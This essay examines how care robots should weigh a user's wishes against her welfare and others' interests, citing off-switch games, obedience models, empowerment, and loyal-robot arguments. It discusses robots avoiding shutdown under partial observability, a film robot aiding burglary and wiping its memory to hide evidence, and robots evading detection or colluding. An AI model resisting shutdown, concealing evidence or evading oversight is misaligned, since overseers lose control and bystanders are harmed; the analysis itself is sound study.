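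Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the numbers. Each action gets a score from −1 to +1 for preventing harm, −2 to +2 for benefit and −1 to +1 for respecting autonomy. The robot subtracts the scores for staying silent from the scores for notifying the overseer. It prefers to notify if at least one of these is true:

- Notifying is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
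- Notifying is at least 3 points better for benefit.
- Notifying is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

The table applies the rule to three medicines that Joan might refuse. The harm and autonomy scores for the heart tablet follow an example in the paper, and the other numbers are invented.

| Medicine | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
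|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Cream for a mild itch | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept her refusal |
| Painkiller for severe pain | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

Under this rule, Joan's autonomy can never outweigh a single point of harm. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, so overriding her is hard paternalism, though fairly mild, because the doctor can still accept her refusal. Sorell and Draper's framework would normally put her autonomy first. The robot also cannot consider her reasons. If she refuses the tablets because they make her dizzy and she fears a fall, the doctor's figures stay the same and the robot sends the email anyway.

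A computer derived the rule from examples. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), an ethicist describes a case, scores the two possible actions and states which is right. The software starts with a rule so broad that it accepts every answer, then raises the minimum scores until the rule excludes the wrong ones. If this also excludes a right answer, the software adds another clause to cover it. When two cases have identical scores but the ethicist judges them differently, the software detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a new consideration or a finer scale. Anderson and Anderson say they had earlier proved that fixed weights for each duty cannot capture how the duties interact. If they are right, subtracting a fixed A, as in the calculation for Joan, is too crude.

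To test the rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas, including medication reminders and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them worked on the project and agreed every time, and without that person the figure is 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from the cases that the software had learned from. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that they should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. However, a robot that reminds someone to take her tablets faces a similar question whenever she refuses. The test also could not show whether patients would accept the robot's decisions.

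A later version chose among six actions by scoring each on seven duties. In one example, warning the patient violates her autonomy by 1 point and notifying someone violates it by 2 (slides from Internet2, an American research-network consortium, 2017). Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running their approach on a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

Researchers have continued to develop explicit rules. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) considers a patient who refuses medicine and treats the ethical principles as competing arguments with different weights. It draws on a system that can estimate the risk of physical harm from the patient's mental condition and the severity of her illness. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses nine social, legal and ethical rules to constrain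 a rehabilitation robot while it runs. The robot counts a patient's exercises, asks for feedback and can alert staff if something seems wrong.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually need only the duty to produce enough expected wellbeing. On that view, Joan's refusal would matter only as far as ignoring it made her life worse.

### Assistance games

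An assistance game is a formal model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being certain what they are. The robot treats her words and actions as evidence, so a refusal can change its estimate of what is good for her.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The plan is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0, but the robot does not know U.

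If she always makes the choice that is better for her, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. She will allow the plan if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two numbers:

- the chance that the plan is good × its average benefit when it is good
- the chance that the plan is bad × its average harm when it is bad

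If we leave out autonomy and the downside of asking, messaging the nurse at once is worth 5 and waiting for Joan's permission is worth 8. The difference of 3 is the 20% chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss of 15 it would cause. The robot therefore has a reason to defer to Joan even though it is fairly sure she is wrong and the model places no value on her autonomy.

But this reason to wait disappears as the robot becomes more certain. If it were 99% sure that the message would help, waiting would gain only 0.15, and a moment's annoyance could cancel that. It also depends on her judgement. With the original numbers, waiting is better than acting only if her answer is right more than 73% of the time.

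Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for people who sometimes make mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how much more likely she is to allow the plan as its value to her rises. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is uncertain and her choices track what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The paper adds that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

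The formula does not guarantee that, because somebody has to estimate how good the user's judgement is. If a maker assumes that people over 80 answer carelessly, its robots will defer to them less. Making the robot extremely uncertain would not solve the problem either. It would defer readily but be of little use, because it would not know which actions were worth proposing.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows, and shows that the best strategy can then include avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Avoiding shutdown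 might save Joan's life if the robot has detected a gas leak that she cannot smell, but it would be infuriating if the sensor were faulty.

### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from her past orders and acts on that. In the paper's model, each action has several features, and some matter more to the person than others. She knows how much each feature matters to her, but she sometimes gives an order that does not best serve her preferences.

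Suppose Joan has asked for decaffeinated coffee every evening for months and one evening asks for ordinary coffee. An obedient robot makes it, and she lies awake until three. A robot that infers her preferences may guess that she misspoke and make decaf. Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of a person's orders, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

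The result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. For example, Joan may have wanted ordinary coffee for a visiting friend, but the robot's model doesn't account for guests. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still learned the person's preferences eventually.

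Ruth's refusal to go for walks shows why missing features are damaging. Her robot represents only her mood and her health, and assumes she wants both to improve. Staying at home is worse for both, so the robot can explain her refusal only as a mistake. If its model included her husband's fear of being left alone, her refusal would make sense.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, so the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, the check helped robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the performance of the others after the first ten orders.

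A robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates the person's preferences. One method, maximum likelihood estimation, selects the preferences that make her past orders most probable. A robot that uses it follows her first order if any preferences could justify it. It also acts the same way even if its maker has misjudged how error-prone she is, which would partly protect older users from a maker who assumes that they are careless. But the proof assumes a particular pattern of mistakes, in which serious ones are rarer than trivial ones, and someone who is confused or addicted may not fit it. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience.

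Neither the off-switch paper nor Milli and colleagues tested their models on people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with human players in the building game Minecraft, in a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. Players finished a building in fewer actions with the assistant's help. This is encouraging evidence that software can cope with a vast number of possible goals, but a wrong guess in Minecraft wastes only a few virtual blocks, and helping one willing player is easier than serving several people who want different things.

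### Empowerment

A robot may be able to help without guessing what its user wants. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the information that her actions and the later state of the world share:

empowerment = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once her actions are known

For example, a woman in a wheelchair might be in a hall with four doors and try each one equally often. If all four open, the room she ends up in shows which door she chose, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If two are stuck, trying either of them leaves her in the hall, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If all four are stuck, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is zero.

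A robot that frees one of the two stuck doors raises her empowerment from 1.5 bits back to 2. It doesn't need to know whether she wants the kitchen or the bathroom, because the formula contains no term for how much she values each room. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) therefore give their simulated assistant no information about anyone's goals. An assistant that tries to infer goals might guess that she wants the kitchen and leave the bathroom door stuck.

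A robot that maximises Joan's empowerment will often have a reason to obey her. If her spoken orders count as actions, the robot gives her more influence over what happens by following them than by ignoring them. But empowerment also includes influence she may not want. She has very little influence over anything while she is asleep, so a robot that maximised her empowerment over the next hour might keep her awake.

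The exact definition of empowerment affects how a robot behaves. Many assistants use "effective" empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. Someone who could go anywhere but sits in the same chair every afternoon has an effective empowerment of zero, because his actions never vary. A robot might therefore pester him to try something else. The original definition avoids this problem by measuring the most influence he could have if he varied his actions. Both versions are too hard to calculate exactly in a setting as complicated as a home, so a real robot would have to approximate them.

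Researchers have tested empowerment with a few real users, though not in care. In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues tested a related measure with people steering a simulated lunar lander. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues built a programming assistant that leaves important decisions to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. A home robot could similarly set out a woman's breakfast things and let her choose what to eat. Yang and colleagues tested their assistant only in simulation, where helping the user sometimes reduced a bystander's empowerment.

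### Shared control

Shared control, which Collier and colleagues used for their robot arm, avoids an all-or-nothing choice between obeying and overriding. Many systems raise α, the software's share of control, as confidence in the software's estimate of the person's goal increases, regardless of how much help she wants.

Blending works badly when the two commands conflict sharply. If a woman steers her wheelchair to the left of a table and the software steers to the right, an equal blend may drive her straight into it. When the commands differ less, the blend is a real compromise. If the two commands are equally strong and at right angles, the chair moves about 18 degrees away from her chosen direction with α at 0.25, and 45 degrees away with α at 0.5.

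Collier and colleagues found that people tended to feel less in control as this angle grew, and they suggest measuring it continuously as a proxy for part of the user's sense of agency. A user could set a limit of, say, 20 degrees, beyond which the software would have to slow or stop the chair instead of turning it further. She might accept a larger angle in a crowded shop than in her own kitchen.

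Researchers have tried this approach with more of its intended users than they have the other approaches, as in the studies of spinal cord injury and feeding robots. In another study that Collier and colleagues cite, people who could customise how a system blended the commands chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

People may also prefer not to keep adjusting the robot. When Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for α, the participants did not move it during the task in two-thirds of trials. The researchers suspect that using the dial demanded too much attention. People may find it easier to set limits before they start.

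### Instructions given in advance

An advance instruction records what the user wants the robot to do in a situation that has not yet arisen. It should specify what triggers the robot's action, what the robot does, whom it tells and how the user can cancel it. Louis, who often falls, might give these instructions:

- If I fall and don't answer within two minutes, call my neighbour.
- If I say I'm all right, wait twenty minutes and ask again.
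- Don't tell my daughters-in-law unless I go to hospital.

A would be lower if Joan had agreed to the override in advance. If she had told the robot last month to message the nurse whenever she missed a heart tablet, A might fall from 6 to 1, and overriding tonight's refusal would be worth 4 instead of −1. A should not fall to zero, because she is refusing now and may have changed her mind for a good reason.

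Philosophers call an agreement that binds one's later self a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Such an agreement is of little use if the user can cancel it when she is tempted, but if she can never cancel it, the robot may hold her to a wish she has outgrown. One compromise is to delay any change. If Joan had asked the robot to limit her to one whisky a night, it could wait until the next morning to apply a new limit. A delay would be unacceptable for a locked door, since she might need to get out during a fire.

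Dementia makes the conflict between past and present wishes harder to resolve. Suppose Walter, while he was well, told the robot never to let the neighbours see him outside in his pyjamas, because he would be ashamed. Now he has dementia and is happily watering the roses in them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the decisions people make while competent should govern their later care, even if they then seem content with something else, because those decisions express their values for their whole lives. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people cannot foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that their present interests should count. Dresser's view seems more convincing here, since Walter enjoys the garden and feels no shame. Dworkin's is stronger when the earlier wish reflects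 something central to a person's life, such as a religious rule about food.

In England and Wales, only an advance refusal of medical treatment can be legally binding. Walter's instruction about his pyjamas would therefore not bind his carers, although they would have to consider it as one of his past wishes.

Advance instructions also depend on people being willing to give them. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports the views of residents and care staff, among others. All groups agreed that if a resident refuses to attend therapy after a robot's reminder, her autonomy should take priority over the wish to care for her, although one participant put safety first when staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards. Residents should also be able to decide whether the robot only reminds them about therapy or also accompanies them there.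 But one resident was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to "burden" it too much. People like them may keep the maker's default settings, so a member of staff or a friend should go through the choices with them.

### Letting the user overrule a refusal

However the robot makes its decisions, it will sometimes refuse wrongly. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot must give reasons for refusing an order and that people should be able to overrule it in at least some cases. They propose that the robot check first whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it is lawful and ethical, and finally whether it would disrupt something more important. To overrule a refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. The user cannot overrule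 a refusal that protects other people, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

The proposal is less clear about risks to the user herself. Slavkovik and colleagues say in one place that she may overrule a refusal that protects only her, but in another that she may not if obeying would directly cause serious harm. Their example is a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner into the path of a car. Mill's bridge example suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The owner does not know about the car, so the robot should stop her and tell her. If she has time to understand the danger and still insists, the refusal can no longer be justified as protecting her from a mistake.

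Another example in the paper is a robot that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The paper ranks this among the refusals a person could most reasonably reject. Joan, who is not an alcoholic, should certainly get her whisky under such a scheme. It is harder to say what the robot should do for a man who is already drunk, since his acceptance of liability would mean very little. If he had given the robot an instruction while sober, following it would probably be better than letting him overrule the refusal on the spot. The paper proposes the scheme but reports no trial, so it is unknown whether users would read the robot's reasons or simply learn to press the override button.

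## Should a robot serve only its user?

In the film *Robot and Frank* (2012), a care robot helps its user commit burglary because planning the crimes does him good. Frank is a retired cat burglar with dementia, and his son bought the robot to keep him healthy with good food, a fixed routine and projects such as gardening. Frank teaches it to pick locks instead. Together they steal an antique copy of *Don Quixote* from the library and then jewels from the rich young man redeveloping it. Frank's condition improves greatly. According to The Society Pages' *Human robot care relations* (2020), the robot allows the thefts as long as they keep him engaged. An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, observes that the robot knows what stealing is but not that it is wrong.

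The robot is working properly, but its objective counts only Frank's wellbeing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an afternoon of gardening is worth 1 to Frank, planning a burglary is worth 3, and the burglary harms its victim by 5. The robot compares 3 with 1 and chooses burglary. It would make the same choice even if it predicted the victim's distress perfectly, because that distress has no weight in its calculation. Prison does have some weight, since it would be bad for Frank, but that only gives the robot a reason to keep him from getting caught. When the police close in, the robot persuades Frank to wipe its memory, which holds the evidence.

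### Russell's argument against loyal robots

Frank's robot is loyal, meaning it counts only its user's interests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, argues against such robots in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in "Russell's Human Compatible", a critical review on Overcoming Bias. Russell imagines a robot named Robbie whose owner, Harriet, cares nothing for other people.

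Under strict liability, Harriet would pay for any damage Robbie does, even if she is not at fault. Russell argues that this would only ensure that Robbie acts undetectably. Suppose a theft gains Harriet 3, the penalty is 20 and the chance of detection is 50%. The theft is then worth 3 − 0.5 × 20 = −7 to her, so Robbie leaves the money alone. If he finds a way to cut the chance of detection to 10%, the theft is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and he takes it. Doubling the penalty would deter him again, but only until he got the chance of detection below 7.5%.

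The law could make wrongdoing harder to hide. TeachWithMovies' *Robot and Frank*, a lesson plan for schools, raises the question of whether the manufacturer should be liable for Frank's burglaries. A manufacturer that expected to be liable would have a reason to build a robot that refuses to steal, or one whose records the user cannot erase. Permanent records would have stopped Frank from erasing the evidence, but they would also preserve everything else the robot recorded in his home.

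Liability is less useful against Russell's other worry, that a loyal robot would take small, legal advantages for its user, such as pushing in at the checkout whenever it could. Russell thinks people mostly refrain from such things because they understand the moral principles involved or aren't ingenious enough to find the loopholes, but a robot might find the loopholes without understanding the principles.

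For example, Joan's robot could book three doctor's appointments every week in case she needs one, and cancel the spare ones at the last minute. Joan benefits, but another patient waits an extra day or two. If all 2,000 patients at the practice had robots that did this, the diary would fill with appointments nobody meant to keep. Joan would then struggle to see a doctor when she was ill, but neither she nor any other patient would have lost enough to justify a lawsuit.

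### Why nobody would buy an impartial robot

An impartial robot counts everyone's interests equally, so it would not fill the doctor's diary for Joan's sake. But it might also leave Joan, because millions of people need help more than she needs someone to do up her cardigan. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports a talk in which Russell imagined a household robot abandoning its family to help impoverished people in Sudan. He argues in the book that no one would buy such a robot, so no one would make one and it would do no good.

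This argument is about private buyers. A care home that buys a robot for 40 residents may well want it to treat them all equally, and New York State has given robots to hundreds of people who did not pay for them. Still, a woman who needs a robot to get her out of bed has to know that it will be there in the morning. Help is worth more to people when they can rely on it, so even a designer who cares about everyone equally might build robots that usually stay with one person.

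An impartial robot also wouldn't have to treat everyone alike. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell points out that if a machine maximises the sum of everyone's interests, a choice that affects only one group will reflect that group's values. Joan's lunch matters to hardly anyone else, so an impartial robot would cook what she likes. But other people can nearly always use the robot's time.

Russell suggests that Robbie should have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid for him, and that society might compensate her when it wants him to help others. Linking loyalty to price seems reasonable for deciding how Robbie spends his time. It would be a much worse way to decide how much harm he may do to others, because the owner of an expensive robot would then be entitled to do more damage to the neighbours than the owner of a cheap one.

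### What happens when the user counts for more

Hanson complains that Russell "doesn't seem to notice" a problem with this compromise. Any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. A simple formula shows why:

score of an action = user's gain − w × other people's loss

A loyal robot has w = 0 and an impartial one has w = 1. The table applies different values of w to an action that benefits the user by 3 and harms a bystander by 5.

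| Weight on the bystander (w) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2 |

With a weight of 0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot goes ahead although it does more harm than good. A designer could raise the weight to 0.75, but the robot would still act when the user gains 4 and someone else loses 5. Any weight below 1 allows some actions that do more harm than good.

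Hanson is right about this, but even a weight of 1 would not rule out burglary. If the rich developer hardly missed his jewels and lost only 2 units of wellbeing, an impartial robot would help Frank gain 3. Counting the fear and mistrust that theft spreads would add little to the loss if people never found out.

Another flaw in the formula is that it gives the same weight, w, to harming strangers and to helping them. Suppose Joan would lose 1 if her robot left for an hour, and a stranger would gain 10. The robot will stay only if w is below 0.1. But with a weight that low, it would also make a stranger lose 10 so that Joan could gain 1, which makes it dangerous to other people.

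In the comments under Hanson's review, one reader claimed that a negative weight on harming others is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. Another replied that an objective can treat losses and gains differently, provided it measures both from the current situation. For example, a designer could weight strangers' gains at 0.05 and their losses at 2. Joan's robot would then stay with her, because 0.05 × 10 is less than 1, and Frank's would reject the original burglary, which scores 3 − 2 × 5 = −7.

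Separate weights seem to be the best simple answer to Hanson's objection, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a loss. If Joan's robot carries a neighbour's shopping upstairs every week for a year and then stops, the neighbour may feel harmed, while Joan may think she has only ended a favour.

Slides by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), refer to a result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining different people's interests. If people agree about how likely each outcome is, and a robot's policy cannot be changed to benefit one of them without making another worse off, then the policy maximises some weighted sum of their interests. This supports adding interests together, but it does not specify the weights.

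### Robots that police each other

Hanson also argues that Russell pictures a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he says, other people's robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. Robbie would find it hard to steal, jump queues or exploit loopholes. Robot servants would cause no more trouble than clever human servants.

This is plausible at a supermarket checkout, where a dozen robots could see Robbie push in and the shop could ban him. It is less plausible where nobody is watching or where some people have no robot. A $20,000 humanoid would give its owner an advantage over a neighbour who can't afford one, and the neighbour most needs protection. Robots that constantly watched each other would also keep the people around them under surveillance.

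Loyal robots might not police each other. Robbie would gain nothing for Harriet by reporting a robot that cheats a stranger, and he might gain a lot for her if the two robots agreed to ignore each other's cheating. If a neighbour's robot books three doctor's appointments, Robbie's easiest response is to book four. Hanson's argument works best where a shop, a surgery or a court sets the rules and can punish robots that break them.

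### Forbidding harm outright

A designer could avoid weights by forbidding the robot to harm anyone other than its user. Frank's robot would then refuse the burglary whether it was worth 3 to him or 300. An error in its estimate of the developer's loss would not change the decision, and a user could not persuade it to help by exaggerating how much good a theft would do him. These are advantages over a calculation in which a small error can change the result from −0.5 to 0.5.

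The rule becomes unworkable when it covers risks. A robotic wheelchair might bump into somebody on any trip along a busy pavement. If the rule forbids every risk of harm, the user can never go out. If it forbids only risks above 1 in 10,000, the chair may go out, but the permitted risks add up. A chair that passes 20 people a day, with a 1-in-20,000 chance of hitting each of them, stays within the limit every time but has about a 31% chance of hitting at least one person in a year.

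Some harms are also too common to forbid. Joan's robot and her neighbour's both make noise when they vacuum. If vacuuming benefits the owner by 1.5 and harms the person next door by 1, each neighbour is 0.5 better off when both robots vacuum, but a ban on harm would stop them. Counting harm to others double would also stop them, since 1.5 − 2 is negative. People put up with each other's noise partly because they make some themselves, and a robot that judges each action alone won't take this into account. An absolute ban would be worse in an emergency, when it might stop a robot from breaking a neighbour's fence to get Joan out of a fire.

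Combining the two methods would probably work better than using either alone. The robot could have fixed bans on a short list of deliberate wrongs, such as theft, fraud and assault. For ordinary risks and nuisances, it could weigh harms against benefits, counting other people's losses at least as much as the user's, with a limit on the total risk it creates in a year. Neither part would clearly stop it from booking spare appointments, because each booking harms other patients so little. In such cases, the maker could ask what would happen if every robot did the same.

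### Several people, one robot

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot knows what everyone wants. In the assistance games described earlier, however, the robot had to learn one person's preferences, and she had every reason to teach it well. That incentive changes when several people share the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise a combination of everyone's payoffs, usually their sum, while each person tries to maximise only her own.

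Suppose two sisters, Edna and Vera, share a robot that can put on a concert, deal cards or take them for a walk. Each sister divides 10 points among the options to show how much she would enjoy each one.

| | Concert | Cards | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edna | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Vera | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 6 | 8 | 6 |

If both sisters are honest, the robot deals the cards and each gets 4. But Edna can do better by giving all 10 of her points to the concert. The totals are then 10 for the concert, 4 for cards and 6 for the walk, so the robot puts on the concert, which is really worth 6 to Edna and nothing to Vera. If Vera also exaggerates, the concert and the walk tie at 10, and a coin toss gives each sister 3 on average. Each sister does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate, they both end up worse off than if they had told the truth.

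Better scoring cannot fully solve this problem. Fickinger and colleagues treat the robot as a kind of voting system, in which people vote by showing it what they like, so that they can apply a theorem the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If the robot's method involves no chance, and people care far more about what the robot does later than about the teaching itself, only two kinds of method give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do. One restricts the robot to two possible courses of action, and the other is a dictatorship, in which one person chooses.

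A robot that serves only its user is such a dictatorship. The user has no reason to mislead it, because nobody else's wishes count. If the robot also considers her sister or her carer, she may have a reason to exaggerate. Impartiality has this drawback even if the robot never leaves her to help strangers. The incentive to exaggerate is also a reason to settle some household questions by a vote between two options, since no voter can then gain by voting for the option she likes less.

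Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people on a small grid, with a robot that learned their preferences from the routes they took. When their preferences were compatible, the second person did best by taking the route she actually liked best. When their preferences conflicted, software found a misleading route that served her better. Because the people were simulated, the results show that a common learning method can be manipulated, but not how often families would do so.

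The robot could partly discourage pretence by letting each sister control it for several evenings instead of asking what she likes. If Vera pretended to prefer cards to walks, she would lose 2 every evening. If the robot's later choice were worth at most 6 to her, she would lose more than she could gain by pretending for more than three evenings. However, this assumes that the robot acts on the result only once. If it followed the result for a year, she could gain much more, and the trial period would have to be far longer. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can still manipulate the robot when the periods of teaching and acting are equally long.

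Honest demonstrations have a drawback too. Edna would choose the concert every evening and Vera the walk, so the robot would never learn that both quite like cards. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that usually carries out a person's choice only if she has not chosen it before. Edna would have to move on to cards, and the robot would learn her whole ranking. It still would not know how strong her preferences are, so it might not make the best choice.

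Adding the scores is itself open to question. If Edna valued the concert at 9, it would beat the cards by 9 to 8 even though Vera would get nothing from it. Multiplying the scores instead gives 9 × 0 = 0 for the concert and 4 × 4 = 16 for the cards. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared the two methods in choices that affect several groups, and found that people strongly preferred the compromises that score highest under multiplication. A sum also counts spite, so if Edna enjoyed ruining Vera's evening, her enjoyment would earn points like any other. Russell wrote in Scientific American that some people are "just plain evil" and that robots should not help them, but a robot would need some way to tell spite from a love of concerts.

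### Nudging the user to treat others better

A robot could also benefit other people by changing how its user behaves. In *Robotic Nudges*, the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin describe a robot that taps a parent absorbed in work to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for hours. They also suggest that a robot might smile when children share their toys, or mention a charity appeal to an owner with money to spare.

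The robot's tap on the parent's shoulder is not paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition, because its purpose is to help the child rather than the parent. Borenstein and Arkin say that such nudges go beyond the bounds of paternalism, which they regard as controversial enough already. They also raise the objection that the tap could be "moral paternalism", which means protecting someone from the corruption of her own character. It would be if the robot's designer wanted to make the parent a better person for the parent's own sake.

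A nudge that isn't paternalistic still needs to be justified, but the justification depends less on the parent's consent and own good and more on what she owes other people. She owes her child attention, so a reminder seems fair even if it annoys her. But a robot that kept urging her to spend her Saturday on an adult literacy campaign, another cause that Borenstein and Arkin mention, would be presumptuous, because she doesn't owe the campaign her time. Mill would have allowed force against her to prevent harm to others, but not to make her generous.

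Borenstein and Arkin describe three ways to set up these nudges:

- With "opt in", the robot nudges only if the user has chosen it.
- With "opt out", it nudges until the user turns this off.
- With "no way out", the user cannot turn it off, much as some cars have fixed speed limiters.

Opting in respects the user most, but the people who choose it will mostly be those who already want to be kinder. Opting out would reach more people because few bother to change a default setting, but for the same reason it may leave them feeling controlled by the machine. The last design needs a much stronger justification, such as preventing serious harm. A fixed speed limit on a robotic wheelchair in a crowded shop would meet that standard, but a robot that withheld help from Nina until she said please, as in the focus groups, would not. Withholding help also goes well beyond a nudge.

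Someone also has to decide what counts as treating others better. Borenstein and Arkin use the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice as an illustration, but acknowledge that other theories would recommend different behaviour. They leave open whether designers should build such robots at all. One argument for building them is that a user can switch a robot off, so its influence is easier to reverse than that of a drug meant to improve people's morals. The main danger is misuse, because a company whose robots nudge people to give to charity could steer them towards its own favourite causes.

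There is little evidence that the nudges would work. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021), in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, showed 136 people in Japan a video of animated robots tidying a meeting room. When one robot's battery ran out, another shared its power. Viewers then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to the robot that had run out. Those who saw the kind act at the end of the video offered 512 yen on average, compared with 409 yen when it came at the beginning. The difference, about 0.36 standard deviations, only just reached statistical significance. Adding a scene with a selfish robot made no significant difference.

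In a follow-up, *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*, Hang, Ono and Yamada (2022) also tested generosity towards people. They showed 128 people the same incident through the eyes of either the robot that gave help or the one that received it. Those who saw the receiver's view offered more to a robot, but not significantly more to another participant. The two differences were of similar size, at roughly 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations, so the study is too small to show that the nudge increases generosity towards robots but not towards people.

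In both experiments, the money was imaginary and the viewers had no relationship with the robots, so neither shows that a companion robot could get its user to ring a lonely sister. To test this, researchers could recruit users who agree to be prompted to ring their sisters, turn the prompts on for a random half, and ask the sisters a few months later whether they had heard from the users more often.

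## What do these robots do to family, carers and bystanders?

A robot can affect people nobody asked it to influence. Suppose Ruth's robot waits in the hall every evening so that it can open the front door if she decides to go out, and her husband, who has dementia, cannot get past it to the bathroom. The cause might be the robot's objective, if its software has learned that waiting there gives Ruth more freedom. It might be the robot's presence, if any machine of that size would block the hall. Or it might be how the family deployed it, if their son put the charging dock in the wrong place. Who can fix the problem depends on the cause, since the son can move the dock himself but the maker would have to fix the objective.

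### Measuring harm to a bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues studied how an assistant's objective can harm a bystander. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a target square, score a point when they reach it, and then get a new target. Neither can walk through a box. The assistant can move boxes and learns by trial and error to help the user. Its training doesn't reward or penalise it for what happens to the bystander.

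The researchers measured the harm as a loss of empowerment, or influence over what happens next, by comparing two assistants in the same grid:

bystander disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

A positive result means that the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than the reference assistant did, which acted at random in the experiments.

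For example, if the trained robot blocks two of the four doors in Ruth's hall and the reference robot blocks none, the trained robot disempowers her husband by 0.5 bits, the same loss that two stuck doors caused the woman in the wheelchair. The measure also registers a loss if the robot steers him into the kitchen whatever he does, because his actions no longer affect where he ends up. His final location alone would not show this loss, since the kitchen was always open to him.

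Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant, and the bystander loses more from them than he gains in other ways, he ends up disempowered. Suppose the assistant takes 10 extra actions of this kind, each reduces his empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, and his other gains come to at most 2 bits. He then loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it cannot predict how often a real robot would choose these actions. But it does show that a narrow hall is not enough to cause the harm, because the assistant also has to keep taking advantage of it.

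### How objective and ability changed the results

The researchers trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's target, or to infer the target and help the user reach it. They also varied what the assistant could do, and tested each version in 100 randomly generated layouts. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

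| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
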